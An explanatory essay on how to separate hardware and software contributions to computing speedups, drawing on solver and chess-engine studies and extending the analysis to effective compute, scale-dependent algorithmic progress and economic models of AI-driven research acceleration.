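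For example, a processor might go from 2.0 to 2.4 billion cycles a second while its memory goes from 100 to 120 billion bytes a second and the delay before data arrive shrinks in proportion. Every program that fits in memory and doesn't wait for anything outside the machine then runs 1.2 times as fast. If only the processor's clock speeds up, a program that spends its time waiting for main memory gains almost nothing, while one whose data stay in the caches closest to the processor still runs 1.2 times as fast, because those caches usually share the processor's clock.

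Manufacturers rarely produce a new hardware generation by speeding up every operation by the same factor. Clock rates levelled off after about 2005, according to BestHub, while the combined performance of many cores kept doubling. If a new laptop sorts a list five times as fast as one from ten years earlier, a faster clock probably accounts for only a small part of the gain.

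## Measuring hardware gains and software gains separately

New computers usually run new software, so a comparison between an old machine and its successor measures both changes at once. Separating them takes four timings instead of two.

### The crossed test

In a crossed test, someone runs the old and the new software on both the old and the new hardware. The times for one job might be:

| | Old hardware | New hardware |
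|---|---|---|
| Old software | 1,000 seconds | 100 seconds |
| New software | 200 seconds | 5 seconds |

New hardware alone makes the job 10 times as fast, and new software alone makes it 5 times as fast. If the two gains multiplied, the job would be 50 times as fast with both and take 20 seconds. It actually takes 5 seconds, which is 200 times as fast, so combining the changes adds a factor of 4 that neither produces alone.

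How much credit each change gets depends on which one we count first:

| Order of counting | Hardware's gain | Software's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware first | 1,000/100 = 10 | 100/5 = 20 |
| Software first | 200/5 = 40 | 1,000/200 = 5 |

In both rows, the hardware and software gains multiply to 200. Taking the geometric mean of each gain across the two orders gives 20 for hardware and 10 for software, which also multiply to 200. This is a reasonable way to share the credit, but it doesn't predict what either change would do by itself.

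The hardware speeds up the old program by a factor of 10 and the new one by a factor of 40, so the difference between the machines can't be separated into a hardware factor and a software factor. If it could, the leftover factor would be 1, and any three of the timings would determine the fourth.

A leftover factor above 1 means the changes reinforce each other. The new program might use vector instructions that the old processor lacks, or keep a table that fits only in the new machine's memory. The factor can also be below 1. If the old program spends most of its time waiting for the disk, either adding memory or installing a program that reads the disk less often would remove most of the waiting, so doing both adds little.

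### Satisfiability solvers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran all four parts of the test in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. A satisfiability solver takes a logical formula and looks for true or false values for its variables that make the whole formula true. The study compared three solvers from 1996 to 2003 with three from 2016 to 2019, on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III and on a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas.

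| | Solved, total for three solvers (of 600) | Solved by at least one (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Old software, old hardware | 158 | 87 |
| Old software, new hardware | 240 | 124 |
| New software, old hardware | 281 | 124 |
| New software, new hardware | 573 | 198 |

Summed across solvers, new hardware alone adds 82 solved formulas, new software alone adds 123, and the two together add 415. About half of the increase therefore appears only when both change. If we instead count formulas solved by at least one solver, new hardware and new software each add 37 on their own, and a third of the increase appears only when both change.

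Fichte and colleagues concluded that software had mattered at least as much as hardware. That fits their results, but a count of solved formulas is a rough measure. A solver gains a formula by cutting its time from 1,000 seconds to 800, but gains nothing by cutting it from 800 seconds to 8. The new solvers on the new computer had also solved nearly all the formulas, so they had few left to gain. Every run had at most 512 megabytes of memory, although the new computer had 128 gigabytes, so the test left out most of what extra memory could contribute.

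Solvers gained very different amounts from the new computer. Grasp (1996) solved 73 formulas on the old computer and 76 on the new one, while siege (2003) went from 37 to 93. Among the new solvers, MapleSat19 solved the fewest formulas on the old computer and the most on the new one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its designers had tuned it for modern hardware. The counts can't prove this, because a computer that sped up every solver by the same factor would have the same effect as a longer time limit, and that can also change which solver comes first.

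### Mathematical programming solvers

In linear programming, a solver chooses quantities that minimize a total, such as cost, within linear limits. Mixed-integer programming also requires some of the quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared commercial solvers from the start and end of that period. For each problem, they used the fastest solver available at the time.

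They ran both generations of solver on the same modern computer. On problems that both could solve within a day, the new solvers were on average 9 times as fast at linear programs and 50 times as fast at mixed-integer ones. To measure the hardware gain, they ran an old solver on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the modern computer, which was about 20 times as fast. Multiplying the hardware and software gains gave a total speedup of about 180 for linear programs and 1,000 for mixed-integer ones.

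The crossed test is missing one timing, because the new solvers won't run on the old computer. Multiplying the gains is still valid, since it counts hardware first and then measures software on the new hardware. In the worked example, this method gives the right total, 10 × 20 = 200. But the 20 includes the factor of 4 that belongs to neither change, and nobody could tell how large that factor is without the missing timing. The factors of 9 and 50 may include something similar.

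Koch and colleagues also measured the hardware gain on linear programs and network problems, then applied it to mixed-integer problems. Even on the linear programs alone, the gain ranged from a factor of 16 to nearly 47. They timed nine mixed-integer problems directly, running old solvers on the Pentium III and new ones on the modern computer. The speedups ranged from 33 to 43,725, so an average of 1,000 is a poor guide to the speedup on any one problem.

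The averages also leave out the problems that only the new solvers could handle. The old solvers failed on 149 of the 240 problems in a standard collection, even with a day on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for these. Counting each failure as if it had taken the full time allowed would make the speedup depend on the time limit. Koch and colleagues got a factor of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. They preferred to report the failures separately, and regarded the newly solvable problems as the more impressive progress.

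Some of that progress depended on memory. One very large linear program, made public in 2008, needed about 256 gigabytes of memory with the methods of the time, and no solver could handle it. In 2009 someone solved it in 139 days by keeping data on disk. That improvement can't be expressed as a finite speedup, because there was no earlier solution time to compare it with. A later computer with two terabytes of memory solved the problem in 16.5 hours, about 200 times as fast as the 2009 run.

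Koch and colleagues also thought that advances in hardware and software had begun to complement each other less. Mixed-integer solvers search a tree of smaller problems, and designers speed them up mainly by shrinking the tree. Newer processors mostly add cores, which search more of the tree at once and so help little when the tree is small. Graphics processors may change this. No leading solver used them in 2020, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that they increasingly help with linear programs.

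### Chess engines

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke limited how many positions the chess engine Stockfish 8 could examine, to imitate slower computers. He estimated that it would match the world champion Garry Kasparov on a 1994 desktop processor, three years before IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat him. His *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) used measured Stockfish speeds instead of general processor ratings and moved the date to 1997. Engines running on desktops of their own time didn't reach that level until about 2006, so better software was worth up to ten years of hardware progress.

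Extra speed helped the chess program Stockfish 8 much more on a slow computer than on a fast one. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, which predict how often one player will beat another. Halving the program's speed lowered its rating by only 14 points at 17.5 million positions per move, but by 335 points at 8,500 positions per move.

For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke ran the reverse test. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Desktop processors had become about 8 times as fast in those years, which was enough to recover 189 Elo points. That is half of the gap between the two versions on a rating list that includes many engines, but only 30% of the gap on a list where versions of Stockfish play each other. The share of the improvement attributed to hardware therefore depends on the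 rating scale as well as the order in which hardware and software gains are counted. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

He had hoped to use a much older engine, Rebel 6, but it lost all of its first 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish. Like the unsolved problems in the solver tests, these losses show that the gap is large but not how large it is.

Which engine is better can also depend on the computer. Engines built on neural networks can beat Stockfish 8 on modern hardware, but Hippke found that one of them, Leela Chess Zero, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to play equally well on a simulated 1990s processor. An old enough computer might not have been able to run Leela at all.

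### Effective compute

Many AI forecasts combine hardware and software gains in one number, called effective compute:

E = A × C.

C is the number of operations that the chips actually carry out in a training run, so it already reflects the limits in the roofline formula. A is algorithmic efficiency, which is set to 1 for a chosen reference method. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation, its A is 10, and a run of 10^22 operations with it is equivalent to 10^23 operations with the reference method.

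The formula assumes that A doesn't depend on C, which is the same separability assumption as before, applied to methods instead of machines. Under this assumption, a method that saves nine-tenths of the computation in a small run also saves nine-tenths in a run a million times as large.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used published results from hundreds of models to estimate that A grew about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, doubling every eight months. The economist Parker Whitfill later argued that the true gain might be about a tenth of that, because larger training runs and better methods tended to appear together, which makes their effects hard to separate in such data.

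### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by training small language models, removing improvements one at a time, and measuring how much more computation each model then needed. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a prediction that a modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that language models commonly used before transformers. The measured gain was 7.9-fold, so the improvements overlapped, and the leftover factor (the measured gain divided by the predicted one) was about 0.36.

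They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, while most later improvements to transformers gave about the same gain at every size tested.

A change in how developers divided their computation also mattered more in large runs. Influential advice from 2020 put most extra computation into larger models, but a 2022 study found that model size and training data should grow equally. By extending these trends to a typical large training run of 2023, about 10^22 operations, Gundlach and colleagues arrived at the following gains over an LSTM:

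| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 |
| Improvements that work equally well at every scale | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The first two rows, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total when measured logarithmically. In a run of 10^16 operations, the same inventions might give only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years.

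The experiments support the claim that transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs do, but the factor of 352 is much less certain. The largest transformer tested had 29 million weights, so the estimate for 2023 is a long extrapolation. A small error in either trend would change the estimate greatly, and more careful tuning might have improved the large LSTMs. The reconstruction also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better training data could explain part of the gap, but Gundlach and colleagues didn't test its effect.

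When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their weights for each token. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. The models differ only in size, so the 63% growth doesn't reflect a steady supply of new ideas.

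### What scale-dependence does to a forecast

If efficiency depends on scale, we have to write effective compute as

E = A(C) × C.

Suppose that computation has quadrupled every year, measured efficiency has tripled, and effective compute has therefore grown twelvefold. One explanation is that researchers triple A every year with new ideas, whatever happens to C. Another is that they made one great invention at the start, and its advantage grows as A = C^0.79, with C in multiples of the first year's amount. Since 4^0.79 is about 3, both explanations fit the past equally well, but they lead to different forecasts:

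| Future growth in computation per year | Growth in E if A triples regardless | Growth in E if A depends only on C |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 12 times | 12 times |
| 2 times | 6 times | 3.5 times |
| None | 3 times | None |

If computation stops growing for five years, effective compute rises 243-fold in the middle column and not at all in the last. Forecasters can't determine which column to use from past growth in E, but they can from an experiment at several scales. This is why small studies like Gundlach and colleagues' matter to forecasts about much larger systems.

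The truth probably lies between the columns. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept that progress so far has favoured large training runs and that the simple product is therefore wrong. But they suggest that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected large runs. A developer with a fixed supply of chips would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. In that case, the last column would be too pessimistic about a world where computation stopped growing.

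### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues use the split between A and C to ask whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and the research produces better algorithms. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if A grows at a rising rate while human labour, computation and other outside inputs stay fixed.

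Nobody can observe A directly, so economists usually estimate it as the growth in capability that the extra computation doesn't explain. Another method is to track the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that the amount needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

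A simple version of their model shows where the condition comes from. Let R be research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiments. In a standard growth model, the amount added to A each year is proportional to

R^λ × A^(1−β).

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as A rises. The growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ/A^β. For steady growth, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Both growth rates can be estimated from past data.

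Now let AI do some of the research, so that R rises with A as A^k. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λk−β), which rises with A only if

(λ/β) × k > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes λ/β equal to 1. They split k into how much efficiency raises capability and how much capability raises research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many benchmarks, which rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in computation. They assume the index rises by the same amount for an equal increase in efficiency. The condition then holds if each extra point on the index raises research effort by about 15%.

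At that threshold, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. Those seven points triple research effort, which is just enough to triple efficiency again.

The present figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, tripling efficiency would raise research effort only about 1.9-fold. AI would still speed up research, but the growth rate of A would fall unless people or chips were added.

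Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a rough calculation. They think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and the staff gave it for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model. But an average since early 2025 could hide a recent rise, and they believe the gain per point has been increasing.

The threshold also depends heavily on how fast efficiency has grown. For the main stage of training alone, they list estimates of 1.5-fold a year in small runs and 2.5-fold in the largest ones. For the whole process of building a model, the estimates go up to 10-fold. If research effort still triples every year, their formula gives these thresholds:

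| Growth in efficiency per year | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

In the last row, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But if research effort had grown ninefold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would be 31%. Such rapid growth in effort is possible, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation spent on running coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. The finding that AI development is still below the threshold is therefore much weaker than the comparison of 9% with 15% suggests.

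The assumption that the index responds equally to efficiency and computation reintroduces separability. The figure of 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of computation. If the benefit of a better algorithm depends on scale, the figure doesn't show what the algorithm would do for a developer whose computation stayed fixed. The model also treats progress as continuous, so it leaves out generation time.

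Even if the condition held, the acceleration might not last. Suppose training requires two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a thousand times as efficient would not quite double overall efficiency. Amdahl's law limits the gain from extra processor cores for the same reason. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it is easy to check whether a change worked, such as when it rewrites a program to run faster.

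### Whether experiments limit software progress

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI spent only about 10% of its 2024 research computation on final training runs and most of the rest on experiments. If AI supplied a hundred times as much research labour but no more chips, progress would depend on how well labour can replace experiments. Let L be labour and X be computation for experiments, with both equal to 1 at the start. Four common assumptions give very different results:

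| Research effort R | R when L rises to 100 and X stays at 1 |
|---|---|
| The smaller of L and X | 1 |
| 2/(1/L + 1/X) | 2.0 |
| √(L × X) | 10 |
| (L + X)/2 | 50.5 |

Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to find out which of these is closest to the truth. They used changes in the relative cost of researchers and computation at AI companies, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, their findings were inconclusive.

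Those who expect a bottleneck can point to Gundlach and colleagues' results. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest in small runs, so a laboratory that tested ideas only at that scale might have missed its importance. An idea could even make small models worse and large ones better. If the best improvements appear only at scale, a hundred times as many researchers would still have to wait for the same large experiments.

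Those who doubt the bottleneck can reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments. A laboratory with enough chips for 100 tests a month could have AI propose 1,000 ideas and test the most promising 100. Many experiments also need less computation as better algorithms let a model reach the same level with less. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI with a fixed supply of chips could concentrate on methods whose benefits are visible in small runs. No one knows whether enough such methods exist, because developers with growing budgets have had little reason to look for them.

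Software progress could slow even without a shortage of chips. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, studied agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Returns to human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' spending included the cost of their experiments, so more money for chips alone might not have helped. However, the agents' results came from a single run.

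Cunningham and colleagues suggest getting better evidence by giving research teams at AI companies randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computation, and with both. This is a crossed test with labour and computation in place of software and hardware. If doubling either one alone did little and doubling both did a lot, each would be limiting the gains from the other.

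### Fast tasks within slow projects

Companies often report gains in one part of AI development, and these can be much larger than the gain in development as a whole. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity with Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

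These figures measure different things in different groups, so they don't contradict one another. Lines of code are only one product of an engineer's work, and AI can write longer programs that are no more useful. Productivity estimates cover more of the work but depend on people's judgement of how long it would have taken without AI. Neither measure includes the time experiments take to run. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that research output rises by less than the speed of AI-assisted tasks, because research needs more than labour.

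Amdahl's law shows how much the speedup of one task can differ from the speedup of the whole project. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. The project then takes 60% + 5% = 65% of its former time, so it is only about 1.5 times as fast. If AI instead makes one training program run 50 times as fast, and waiting for that program took 10% of the project's time, the whole project becomes only about 1.1 times as fast, even if nothing else slows down. To double the speed of development, AI has to speed up tasks that originally took at least half of the time.

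A large gain on one program may also depend on how slow the program was at the start. The MIT researchers who sped up matrix multiplication more than 50,000-fold started with plain Python. If they had started with the processor maker's library, they would have gained almost nothing. An AI company's main training code is usually closer to the library than to plain Python, because its engineers have already spent years making it faster.
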